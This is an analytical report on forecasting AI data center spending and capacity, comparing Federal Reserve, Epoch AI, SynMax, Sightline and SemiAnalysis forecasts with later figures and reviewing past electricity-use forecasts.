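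Brandsaas and colleagues therefore tried three assumptions about the number of new plans per month: a quarter of the average since the start of 2024, the same as that average, and twice that average. The choice makes only a modest difference at the end of 2026, when the mean forecasts are $413 billion, $464 billion and $526 billion. A year later the forecasts range from about $360 billion to $930 billion, with $612 billion in the middle case. Even in the lowest case investment doesn't collapse, because spending on large projects already in the pipeline continues for a few years.

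The economists attach no probabilities to these three cases. The range of $240 billion to $450 billion expresses odds, whatever its faults, but the range of $360 billion to $930 billion only shows what would follow from different assumptions and can't be read the same way.

The middle case assumes "the same pace", but this would be a sharp slowdown from 2025. Developers added nearly $300 billion of plans in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The middle case uses the average over those 21 months, about $57 billion a month, while the average for 2025 alone was about $100 billion. The most optimistic case assumes about $114 billion a month, which is only slightly above the 2025 average.

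### The forecasts against the official figures

The national accounts have no single line for data center investment, so Brandsaas and colleagues constructed one by adding spending on data center structures to spending on computers above its earlier trend. That trend, a line fitted to the years 2015 to 2022, represents spending on the laptops, printers and other machines that businesses would have bought anyway.

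This calculation can be repeated with later data. *Private fixed investment*, a table in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, lists computer spending at $325 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025 and $406 billion for the second quarter of 2026, both at annual rates. Extending a straight line through the 2015 to 2022 data gives about $180 billion and $185 billion for those quarters. Subtracting these amounts leaves roughly $145 billion and $222 billion for data center equipment.

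Readers may confuse the figures for structures with the forecasts, which are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* reports the Census Bureau's figure for August 2026, which excludes racks and servers. Comparing that $85 billion with a forecast of $370 billion would lead readers to conclude wrongly that the forecast had failed completely.

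A reasonable estimate for structures in the fourth quarter of 2025 is $50 billion. Tom's Hardware gives $49 billion for August 2025, and Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026) gives $50.7 billion for April 2026. With that estimate, total data center investment was about $195 billion, 8% above the forecast of $180 billion. The forecast was close, but much of the spending in that quarter must have come from projects already under construction when the list ended.

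The second quarter of 2026 was a harder test. Spending on structures rose from $50.7 billion in April to just over $75 billion in July (Axios, 2026), so the quarter's average should lie between the two. Adding the $222 billion for equipment gives a total of about $270 billion to $300 billion, which is 20% to 26% below the mean forecast but well inside its range of $240 billion to $450 billion.

Revisions could narrow the gap. According to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026), the government later raised investment's contribution to annualized growth in that quarter from about 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. That is a difference of roughly $30 billion at an annual rate in an economy of a little over $30 trillion. Even if all of it were data center equipment, the total would be at most about $330 billion. The choice of trend matters about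 as much. If ordinary computer purchases had stayed at their 2023 level of about $149 billion instead of rising along the trend line, data center investment would have been about $310–330 billion before any revision.

The model correctly predicted a steep rise in spending, but too early. It predicted an increase of $190 billion in two quarters, and the actual increase was closer to $75 billion to $100 billion. High abandonment could explain the shortfall only if developers had dropped 46% to 51% of the plans, more than in any year the economists report. A delay is more plausible. If the forecast rose in a straight line, it would have reached $275 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so actual spending was running about one quarter late.

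Later spending data also point to delay. According to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*, spending on data center construction grew by at least 8% in each of the five months to October 2026. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment, a broader category than computers, grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. If computer spending grew at that rate too, data center investment was about $340 billion, still less than the model had predicted one quarter earlier.

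Part of the delay may come from bookkeeping. Official statistics record a server when its owner buys it, while the model spreads the cost over the whole construction period. If owners buy most of their servers near the end, the model will count the spending too early, and the error will be largest when many big projects have just started. The spending forecast could then be too high even if the predicted buildings are going up on schedule.

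Brandsaas and colleagues also compared the model with official data up to 2025 and found a close match. But this wasn't a backtest, because they used start dates and project values as recorded in September 2025, many of which a forecaster in 2023 or 2024 couldn't have known. The match supports their way of converting projects into spending, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict which plans will go ahead.

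### Discounting requests for power

Grid operators have a similar problem. A developer who wants to build a data center asks the local utility for a connection, stating how many megawatts it needs and from what date. Adding up these requests usually gives a forecast of electricity demand that is much too high. A developer may ask several utilities for power while it decides where to build, so the same data center appears on several lists. It may also file a request before it has land, financing or a tenant, to hold a place in the queue. Companies that do build often ask for more power than they end up using.

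A construction database can merge two reports if it knows that they describe the same campus. For a grid operator it's harder, because the duplicate may be with a utility in another state and under the name of a different company. Operators therefore tend to discount the total instead of trying to identify every request that isn't serious. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, adjusts requested load both for the delays it has observed and for the share of requested power that customers actually went on to use. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

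Expected load at a date = load requested for the date minus the usual delay × realized share

Suppose customers have asked a utility for 1,000 megawatts by June 2027 and a total of 3,000 by December 2027. Earlier customers connected six months late on average and used half of what they had requested. If the new customers do the same, only the 1,000 megawatts requested by June would be connected by December, and they would use 500. This forecast is a sixth of the 3,000 megawatts requested, because the delay reduces the total by a factor of three and partial use halves what remains.

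The realized share has to match the list it is applied to. If an operator measures the share only at connected sites, it corrects for customers who asked for too much power but not for projects that nobody will build, so the forecast also needs an abandonment rate. If the operator measures the share across all past requests, it already includes abandonment, and subtracting abandonment again would make the forecast too low.

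The best-known completion rates come from queues of power plants waiting for permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks these queues across the United States and has found that developers withdraw most of the proposed capacity before building it. A fair completion rate has to be based on old requests, because many recent projects haven't had time to finish. The rate also depends on whether it counts projects or megawatts. If nine 100-megawatt plants are built and one 1,100-megawatt plant isn't, the completion rate is 90% by project and 45% by capacity.

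These rates are a useful warning about queues, but there is little reason to apply them directly to data centers. Solar developers and cloud companies have different customers, costs and sources of money, and they join queues under different rules. The rules also change. If a utility starts to demand a large deposit, many speculative requests will disappear from the list, and a discount based on the old list will be too severe.

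### Do old rates hold in a boom?

The Federal Reserve model applies the history of mostly small projects to a list dominated by very large ones. Brandsaas and colleagues count 278 planned data centers from 2019 to 2022, with an average value of $114 million, and 521 in the first nine months of 2025, with an average just under $2 billion. Even among the 169 earlier projects above $250 million, 90% were worth less than about $1.1 billion. The formula gives a building time of just under 28 months for a $50 billion campus, but this extrapolates far beyond the size of most of the projects it is based on.

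The history of large projects is also incomplete. Of the 113 that had started, only 48 had a recorded completion, and the 20-month average is based on those 48. It leaves out projects that were still under construction, which are more likely to be slow, so the true average is probably longer.

The time from plan to start may be a bigger problem for the 2026 forecast. The model uses 11 months for every project, although large ones took 15 months on average, a difference the economists considered statistically insignificant. But most of the money is in large projects, and starting them four months later would delay the spending by about as much as the official figures suggest. The bookkeeping difference could have produced a similar error, so this assumption isn't necessarily the cause. Still, either one could explain the miss without the boom having created a new kind of delay.

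New delays may also arise. Brandsaas and colleagues mention signs of strain in the supply of land, labor, equipment, power and capital. EC&M's *June Nonresidential Construction Spending Up on Strength of Data Centers* (2026) reports that contractors with data center work had an average backlog of 11 months, compared with 8.5 months for other contractors. A long backlog doesn't by itself show that projects are late, but a new project may have to wait longer for a crew.

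Large projects have been abandoned about as often as small ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But the simulations model whether each project is abandoned independently of the others, while many of today's projects depend on the same few companies and on the same belief that AI will be profitable. If investors lost that belief, developers could cancel many of these projects within a few months. It is hard to estimate how likely this is from an average over more than two decades.

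Forecasters won't know the boom's actual abandonment rate for years. Under the 48-month rule, a plan from September 2025 that never starts may not count as abandoned until September 2029, unless its developer openly cancels it. Until then, it looks the same on the list as a late project. Forecasters can rerun the model whenever Dodge updates its data, and openly cancelled projects will drop out. For the others, they will have to keep choosing between assuming a longer delay and assuming a higher abandonment rate. The choice matters a great deal for the 2027 forecast, because only the late projects will still lead to spending.

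## How accurate have forecasts from tracked projects been?

Epoch AI's forecasts from November 2025 are now old enough to check, though often only against its own later estimates. Besides forecasting when five American sites would pass 1 gigawatt, Epoch forecast that Colossus 2 in Memphis would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would start operating in March 2026.

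### Epoch's dates for the first gigawatt sites

Colossus 2's computing capacity matched the forecast, but only late in the year. In early November 2026, Epoch AI still put the site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents and had projected no further growth before February 2027. By the end of the month, it listed 1.475 million. Fairwater's first phase started slightly late, on April 16.

The forecast gigawatt dates were less accurate. Epoch made these forecasts in total facility power but now ranks sites by IT power, so the table's facility power figures are IT power multiplied by Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4. The table shows both results where either PUE could apply.

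| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW of total facility power | IT power | Total facility power | Date reached | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | March 23, 2026 | +2 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | June 15, 2026 | +4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 636 MW | 763–890 MW | never, on current plans | none |
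| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 811–946 MW | not by November 30, 2026 | at least +6 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | November 1, 2026 (projected) | +4 |

Confusing IT power with total facility power would change the result. In Epoch AI's ranking of November 6, 2026, only New Carlisle had more than 1 gigawatt of IT power. By total facility power, Colossus 2 and Abilene also exceeded 1 gigawatt, and Colossus 2 was the largest.

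The error can be measured in months for four of the five forecasts. All four dates were too early, by an average of at least four months. On Epoch's current schedule, Prometheus will pass 1 gigawatt between January and July 2027, depending on the overhead, which would raise the average error to between 4.5 and 6 months. These errors are large for forecasts made only two to eight months ahead. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as Epoch had expected, counting from the day of each forecast and using the middle of the forecast month as the expected date.

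Epoch's original February date for Colossus 2 matched the plan of the site's owner, xAI, which had projected a 12-month build. The build took about 15 and a half months. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that the site had already reached 1 gigawatt, but Epoch found only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity and moved its date to May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The revised date was off by one month and the original by four, so in this case the images were more useful for correcting the forecast than for making it.

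Outside evidence also gives some support to the June date. In mid-May, the project tracker Cleanview counted 59 gas turbines serving the site, which had no other source of power. Their combined capacity was about 1.3 gigawatts. The count doesn't show how much power the computers were drawing, but a site with far fewer turbines couldn't have passed 1 gigawatt.

The forecast for Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch then called Microsoft Fayetteville, was wrong about size as well as timing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the last two of its four buildings to June 14, three months later than forecast, and treats the site as complete at 636 megawatts of IT power. Total facility power would have to be nearly 1.6 times IT power for the site to reach a gigawatt. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

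### When finished buildings aren't running

The biggest miss was Prometheus, Meta's site in Ohio. In January 2026, Epoch AI expected it to exceed 1,360 megawatts by late that year, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Part of the error came from misjudging what some buildings were for. According to Epoch's *Changelog*, an industry expert said in April that several buildings in the count, including one of the large tents in which Meta houses computers, weren't for AI. Epoch removed them and lowered its estimate of the completed site's computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

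The other buildings at Meta's Prometheus site started later than their appearance suggested. Around June, Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center, saying it had had about 760,000 H100-equivalents since May 28. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives only 419,000 for that date. The estimate for the end of August, 536,000, relies on an infrared drone video showing hot roof vents on four tents but not on two neighboring ones.

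Epoch AI made a similar mistake at Abilene. On April 17, 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operational, with 600 megawatts of total facility power. Five days later, after Oracle's post about 200 megawatts, Epoch AI lowered its count back to two. It also moved the date for 600 megawatts from April 1 to late May, and the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

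Epoch AI's capacity figure was too low in the autumn because Oracle had reported two buildings in September that Epoch AI didn't add to its database until October 28. A forecaster who relied on the database would have started from twice the real capacity in mid-April and about two thirds of it in mid-October.

In another small test, three of four sites fell behind the projections Epoch AI made around June. Epoch expected New Carlisle's next two buildings on June 21 and now dates them to October 19. It expected Prometheus to reach 1 million H100-equivalents on October 1, but the site had only 770,000 at the end of November. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, to have 990,000 by November 15, but the site wasn't among the five largest two weeks later, so it must have had less than 769,000. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million about two weeks early.

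These comparisons are weaker than they look because Epoch AI made both the forecasts and most of the estimates used to check them. Microsoft announced the Fairwater date, and the figures for Colossus 2 come partly from a stock market filing. But in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch inferred the March 23 date from how long earlier buildings took, and the October date from how long buildings usually take to start operating once the roof is finished. Epoch has no confirmation from Oracle of the November 1 date at Abilene, so the error there may be larger than the table shows.

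The target dates for Epoch AI's longer forecasts haven't arrived yet, but some of the forecasts have already changed. In November 2025, Epoch expected Microsoft's whole Wisconsin site to be running by September 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned the site, and Epoch now expects completion in May 2028. Epoch's *Meta Hyperion* still gives January 2028 for the first phase of Meta's Louisiana site, but its projected computing capacity for the site has fallen from about 5 million H100-equivalents to 4.1 million.

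### SynMax's test of an old list

SynMax, a company that sells satellite tracking of construction projects, tested its data on many more sites. It took its database as it stood on September 8, 2025, and selected the 168 projects that its partner IIR Energy listed as due online by June 30, 2026. Together they had 11 gigawatts of capacity. Using an old version of the database avoids the hindsight in the Federal Reserve economists' comparison.

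According to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, only 5.5 of the 11 gigawatts on its list came online on time. The market still added about 10 gigawatts, because another 5.3 came from projects that SynMax added to its database after September 8. The list was therefore wrong about half of its capacity but only about 10% too high on the total.

The list's total was nearly right because two errors almost canceled out. Late projects made it 5.5 gigawatts too high, and missing projects made it 5.3 gigawatts too low. Most of the missing projects that opened within ten months of the vintage date must already have been under construction on that date, because large data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

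Correcting only one of these errors would have made the forecast worse. An analyst who knew that half of the capacity would be late might have cut the forecast to 5.5 gigawatts, about half of what came online. Adding the missing 5.3 gigawatts without allowing for delays would have raised the forecast to 16.3 gigawatts, about 50% above the actual result. The two errors balanced in this test of one list over one period, but a forecast from another list could easily have been too high or too low.

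SynMax's total of 10 gigawatts doesn't quite match its parts. The 5.5 gigawatts from the old list and the 5.3 from later additions add up to 10.8. The difference is too large to be rounding, and SynMax doesn't explain it.

The test also covers SynMax's own predictions. For each project, SynMax estimates an earliest, a median and a latest date, based on how long similar projects took after reaching the same stage of construction. Developers had promised 12 projects, totaling 2.2 gigawatts, for dates before SynMax's earliest estimate. Eleven missed those dates, and the exception was a small 30-megawatt site. This is the clearest result in the test, and it suggests that satellite images are good for identifying deadlines that builders can't physically meet.

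The other results are harder to interpret. SynMax reports 79% accuracy for 39 projects with promised dates between its earliest and median estimates, and 69% accuracy by capacity for all projects promised before its median date. The second group should contain 51 projects, these 39 plus the 12 promised before the earliest estimate, but SynMax gives its size as 100. SynMax also describes the median date as a coin flip, with accuracy near 50%, but the figure beside that description is 69%.

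SynMax's method may have separated late projects from punctual ones well. If "accuracy" always means correctly expecting a delay, then 5.2 of the 7.5 gigawatts promised before the median date were late. Since 5.5 gigawatts were late in total, only 0.3 of the remaining 3.5 could have been. But SynMax doesn't define a success clearly enough to confirm this, and it chose the vintage and published the result to sell the product. It also predicts when construction will end, but checks those predictions against the dates projects come online, which are usually precise only to the quarter.

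### Will half of 2026's capacity be late?

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate warned that 30% to 50% of the large data centers due to open that year would be late. It had counted 140 projects totaling 16 gigawatts (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Developers had announced up to 11 more but showed no signs of building them. Sightline still expected 2026 to beat the record set in 2025, when nearly 6 gigawatts came online.

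In the spring, the Financial Times used SynMax's data to give a similar warning about the United States. *Analytics group signals possible delays*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that about 40% of the sites were at risk of missing their deadlines by more than three months. Around the same time, Bloomberg published an article using Sightline's data, and other outlets turned the article into a claim that half of the year's American capacity would be late or cancelled.

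SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data center forecast, disputed claims that half of 2026 US data center capacity had been canceled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argued that such claims count announcements that nobody should have believed. SynMax then published a lower forecast than SemiAnalysis's in *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers*.

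| | Sightline | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | world; about 12 GW of its list in the United States | United States | North America |
| Capacity in 2026 | 16 GW due | 14–16 GW forecast to open | about 21 GW forecast to open |
| Share late | 30–50% of projects | about 40% of sites | no overall share |
| Meaning of "late" | apparently, slipping into the next year | more than three months behind the deadline | later than a realistic schedule |

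Much of the disagreement is about the total against which late capacity is measured. Six late gigawatts would be half of Sightline's 12 American gigawatts but only 29% of SemiAnalysis's 21. Even SynMax, the more pessimistic of the two firms with a national forecast, expects more capacity to open in 2026 than Sightline had on its American list. Sightline could therefore be right that half its projects are late while the country still opens 14 gigawatts or more. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the two biggest cloud companies alone have more than 5 gigawatts under construction, which suggests that Sightline's list leaves out a lot.

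Estimates of late capacity depend just as much on what is counted as due in 2026. The developer of Cloudburst, a planned 1.2-gigawatt campus in San Marcos, Texas, promised only the first 50 megawatts for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that some public estimates had counted all 1.2 gigawatts as due that year. If the first phase slips, those estimates will show 24 times as much late capacity as the developer had promised for 2026.

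One of SynMax's examples has a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that the developer of OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, had promised only the first building for late 2026 and expected the whole campus in late 2028. Tom's Hardware describes the site as a 1.4-gigawatt campus due in the second half of 2026. Judged by that date, the site looks very late, because only one of its ten buildings was visibly going up in April 2026. Oracle and OpenAI both said that work at the site was on schedule, which could have been true for the first building.

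The definitions of "late" can also classify the same project in opposite ways. A site due in January that opens in November is ten months late by SynMax's rule but still opens in the planned year. A site due in December that opens the following January is only one month late but isn't counted in the planned year's total. Latitude Media reports that 26% of the 110 projects in Sightline's count for 2025 were late, with work continuing into 2026. A three-month rule might have produced a very different share for the same projects.

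Knuhtsen and colleagues make a persuasive case for discounting weak announcements. A developer called Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas, with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. SemiAnalysis doesn't count projects like this as 2026 capacity. Before it takes a project seriously, it looks for at least two of control of the land, a definite source of power, and permits.

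SemiAnalysis has weaker evidence that its own forecast is accurate. Over six months, it changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1% for buildings that big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented space. A stable forecast can still be wrong, so this doesn't show that 21 gigawatts will open. SemiAnalysis also says it successfully predicted 1.7 gigawatts of active power at CoreWeave by the end of 2026, but it made that claim in June, when the prediction could only be checked against CoreWeave's own target.

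Even without the weak announcements, SynMax and SemiAnalysis differ by 5 to 7 gigawatts. Of the 21 gigawatts, SynMax finds that about 2 were planned for sites where nobody had cleared the land. It removes several more because the projects would have to finish before its median completion dates, which it calls statistically unlikely. But half of all projects should finish before a well-chosen median date, so some of these should open in time, and it would be reasonable to discount their capacity rather than drop all of it.

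SynMax also argues that 21 gigawatts could open only if its database were missing projects, and it sees no evidence of this. But its own test is evidence of missing projects, because 5.3 gigawatts came from projects that weren't in the database ten months earlier. Fewer projects could go unnoticed with only half a year left, so the test result isn't enough to support the full 21 gigawatts.

The pace of recent openings favors SynMax. If the 10 to 10.8 gigawatts in its test all opened after September 8, 2025, the market was adding about 12 to 13 gigawatts a year. Reaching 21 gigawatts in 2026 would require much faster additions in the second half of the year.

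Each firm profits from the dispute. Sightline sells market data, SynMax ends its posts by inviting readers to contact its sales team, and SemiAnalysis sells its forecast to investors who may own shares in equipment makers. Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue at length that delays won't hurt those makers. SynMax's total of 14 to 16 gigawatts is more recent than the one in SemiAnalysis's June article, but it is still a forecast rather than a count of the capacity that opened.

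### New Mexico's public filings

SynMax and SemiAnalysis agree that permits and power supply can hold up a project before satellite images show any problem. Oracle is building Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The campus is to run on natural gas, which requires a new pipeline about 17 miles long. The pipeline company, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, applied for fast federal approval in January 2026 and planned to deliver gas by August 15.

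On March 20, the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. On April 13, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) protested the application because it lacked a required statement about historic sites. The company had 30 days to resolve the protest or lose access to the fast procedure, according to Source NM's *Federal regulatory staff protest proposed New Mexico pipeline for data center* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the deadline passed on May 13 and that FERC opened a full review two days later.

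The on-site power plant had problems too. Oracle's partner had applied for two separate gas plants, each just below the 250 tons of pollution a year that would trigger stricter rules. State officials calculated that one of them could emit up to 521 tons. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which are cleaner but still need the gas.

In May, Oracle told FERC that a delay could endanger the project's wider goals, according to iXBT's *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов* (2026). On June 10, it still told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, SemiAnalysis forecast that the site wouldn't have power until 2029. Everything SemiAnalysis cited about the pipeline's approval was in public filings before Oracle's call with investors.

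The state refused the route again in July, and an Oracle spokesperson told Bowling (2026) that the project was still on schedule (*New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*). In August, Energy Transfer moved the pipeline's expected start to February 1, 2027. Oracle again said the project was on schedule (Source NM, *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027*, 2026). Its shares closed 3.7% lower on the day news of the delay spread (Asianet Newsable, *ORCL Stock Drops After 6-Month Delay To Gas Pipeline Project*). Investors following the FERC case had known since May that the August date was unrealistic.

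The February date may be too early as well. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* puts the full federal review at 18 to 24 months. Counted from the start of the review, that period would end between November 2027 and May 2028. In October, the state's attorney general challenged the review for ignoring the data center's own emissions, according to Source NM's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (2026). The air permit is also unresolved. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* reports that the company building the power plant gave up its right to a decision by November 23 rather than risk a refusal.

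These filings show that the pipeline is late, but they don't yet prove Oracle's guidance wrong. The first half of 2027 hasn't begun, and Oracle might count a finished building as delivered before it has full power. Trucks could also bring in some gas, although ServerNews reports that this would support at most 100 to 200 of the campus's planned 2,450 megawatts. Epoch AI still expects the whole campus to be complete in 2028, while SemiAnalysis doesn't expect first power until 2029. Satellite images can't show which forecast is right, because the buildings don't need the air permit and construction has continued without it.

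## How do top-down estimates of computing capacity work, and where do they disagree with project lists?

A project list can only include sites that somebody has found. Top-down estimates avoid this limit by starting from a chipmaker's revenue, an industry's spending or a growth rate, none of which requires knowing where the computers are. But each method assumes that some ratio stays the same, and the forecast goes wrong when that ratio changes.

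### From revenue to chips

Estimating computing capacity from sales takes two steps:

Chips sold = chip revenue ÷ average price per chip

Computing capacity = chips sold × H100-equivalents per chip

If a chipmaker earns $36 billion from AI chips in a quarter and charges $40,000 for each, it has sold 900,000 chips. If each chip has the peak performance of 2.5 H100s, like the processors at Colossus 2, they add up to 2.25 million H100-equivalents.

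The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the price and the mix of products. A mistake about the mix can have little effect on the capacity estimate. Suppose half of the revenue came from an older chip that costs $20,000 and equals one H100. The company then sold 450,000 new chips and 900,000 old ones, which is 50% more chips than the forecaster thought. But together they equal 2.03 million H100s, only 10% less than the estimate, because the cheaper chips are also slower. A mistake about the price has no such offset. If a shortage let the company charge 20% more for everything, a forecaster using the old price would overestimate both chips and capacity by 20%.

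The mix of chips sold can change within a year or two. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from its new B300 chip and less than 10% from the H100. Estimating capacity from sales revenue works least well for companies that make chips mainly for themselves, as Google has done, because they have little revenue from selling chips. Epoch AI's sales database still covers Google and Amazon, and relies partly on analysts' estimates.

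Converting from chips to electricity requires another ratio. The Decoder reports that the chips in the database need over 10 gigawatts of power. About a week later, Epoch AI put the total power capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts. The lower figure appears to cover only the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centers, so 10 gigawatts of chips would need data centers with about 25 gigawatts of capacity. The difference in what the two figures measure therefore accounts for most of the threefold gap between them.

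### From spending to gigawatts

A company's capital spending can also be converted into data center capacity:

IT power added = capital spending on AI ÷ cost per gigawatt

Epoch AI uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. At that cost, a company that puts three quarters of a $100 billion investment into AI would add about 2 gigawatts.

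The hardware cost per watt of leading AI supercomputers has been fairly stable. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025 while power needs grew 2.0-fold, so the cost per watt fell by only about 5% a year, even though the chips changed completely.

American spending data provide a rough check on project lists. Data center investment ran at an annual rate of about $270 billion to $300 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the estimate built from official statistics. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which Epoch AI calls typical, that pays for 9 to 10 gigawatts a year. SynMax's test of its old list implied that 12 to 13 gigawatts a year were opening. The two figures agree fairly well, given that SynMax also counts other kinds of data centers and that companies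 pay for much of the equipment before a site opens.

The same test wouldn't work with Epoch AI's own cost estimates for individual sites. In August 2026, Epoch listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. It had calculated the cost from the power, so dividing the cost by the cost per gigawatt returns the same power figure.

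The harder problem is deciding how much of a company's spending to count. Amazon's budget includes warehouses, and cloud companies buy land for buildings they won't need for years. If an AI developer rents its computers, the spending appears in the owner's accounts, and adding up both companies' announcements would count it twice.

The amount of computing a gigawatt supports also varies by site. Based on Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, a gigawatt of IT power provides about 1.24 million H100-equivalents at Abilene but 790,000 at New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own chips. A forecaster who knew exactly how much both companies would spend could therefore still be wrong by half about how much computing they would get.

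Finally, a top-down estimate needs a forecast of spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Extending the spending trend beyond that point means assuming that lenders and investors will cover the difference. Epoch AI's later case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but it doesn't establish what investors will do in 2028.

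### Extending a growth rate

The simplest method takes a quantity that has been growing exponentially and extends it:

Later capacity = present capacity × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

In June 2026, Epoch AI applied this method to the largest single data center in the world. It listed each site that had set a new record for computing capacity, from a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to Meta's Prometheus with 760,000 in May 2026. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these records gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months.

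Three months later, Epoch AI did the same for IT power and found that it grew 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Dividing the growth rate for computing by the rate for power gives 1.43, so each megawatt supported about 43% more computing every year. That is close to the rate at which Epoch AI reports AI hardware is becoming more energy efficient, roughly 40% a year. The computing trend therefore depends on both builders and chip designers keeping up their pace.

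Fitting a line to so few points leaves a lot of room for error. Epoch AI repeated the computing fit 1,000 times, each time shifting the sizes and dates of the sites by plausible amounts. The middle 90% of the resulting growth rates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of about five to ten months.

A trend can remain accurate despite errors that would make a project forecast badly wrong. Two of the records behind the seven-month figure came from Epoch's early overestimates for Prometheus, but both were close to the trend line, so removing them should barely change the trend.

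### The record of electricity forecasts

Chip-sales databases and satellite surveys are too new to have much of a track record, but forecasts of data center electricity use go back decades. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that half of the American grid might be powering the digital economy within ten years. A far more careful 2007 report to Congress by the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American data centers had used 61 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2006 and would need more than 100 by 2011 if trends continued. Both forecasts were too high. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers had used only 70 terawatt-hours in 2014.

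Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made the best-known global forecast in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015). They projected how much data would pass through the world's data centers and multiplied that by the electricity needed per unit of data, which they expected to fall over time. In their central scenario, data centers would use about 3,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, compared with about 1,100 in the low scenario and about 8,000 in the high one.

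This method's results depend heavily on the assumed improvement in efficiency. Data center traffic rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2018. If the electricity used per unit of traffic had fallen by 10% a year, total electricity use would have more than quadrupled, while a 25% annual fall would have kept it about the same.

In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the world's data centers used 205 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown 6.5-fold. They counted the world's servers, storage drives and network equipment, multiplied each by its typical power use, and added cooling. Energy researchers call this kind of count "bottom-up", but it starts from world totals of equipment rather than individual sites, so it is more like Epoch's chip-sales estimates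 than Epoch's list of data centers.

Over the same period, companies moved their computing from half-empty server rooms to large cloud data centers, ran many programs on one machine, and wasted less power on cooling. Andrae and Edler had set the rate of improvement too low for the years when efficiency improved fastest.

The next failed forecast was too low instead of too high. Lawrence Berkeley's 2016 report, which also counted equipment, projected that American data centers' electricity use would rise from 70 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 73 in 2020. In its 2024 report, the laboratory estimated that use was 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023. If use grew at a steady percentage rate between those years, it was about 106 in 2020, so the forecast was roughly 30% too low. Extending the forecast's trend to 2023 would have given less than half the estimated use. The laboratory also lowered its estimate for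 2014 from 70 to 58.

AI explains a large part of the miss. The 2024 report estimates that servers with AI chips used less than 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 and more than 40 in 2023. More than half of the increase still came from other causes, such as additional ordinary servers with higher power use. Some of the earlier savings also could not be repeated. A data center that lowers its PUE from 2 to 1.1 cuts its electricity use by 45%, but even perfect cooling would then save only another 9%.

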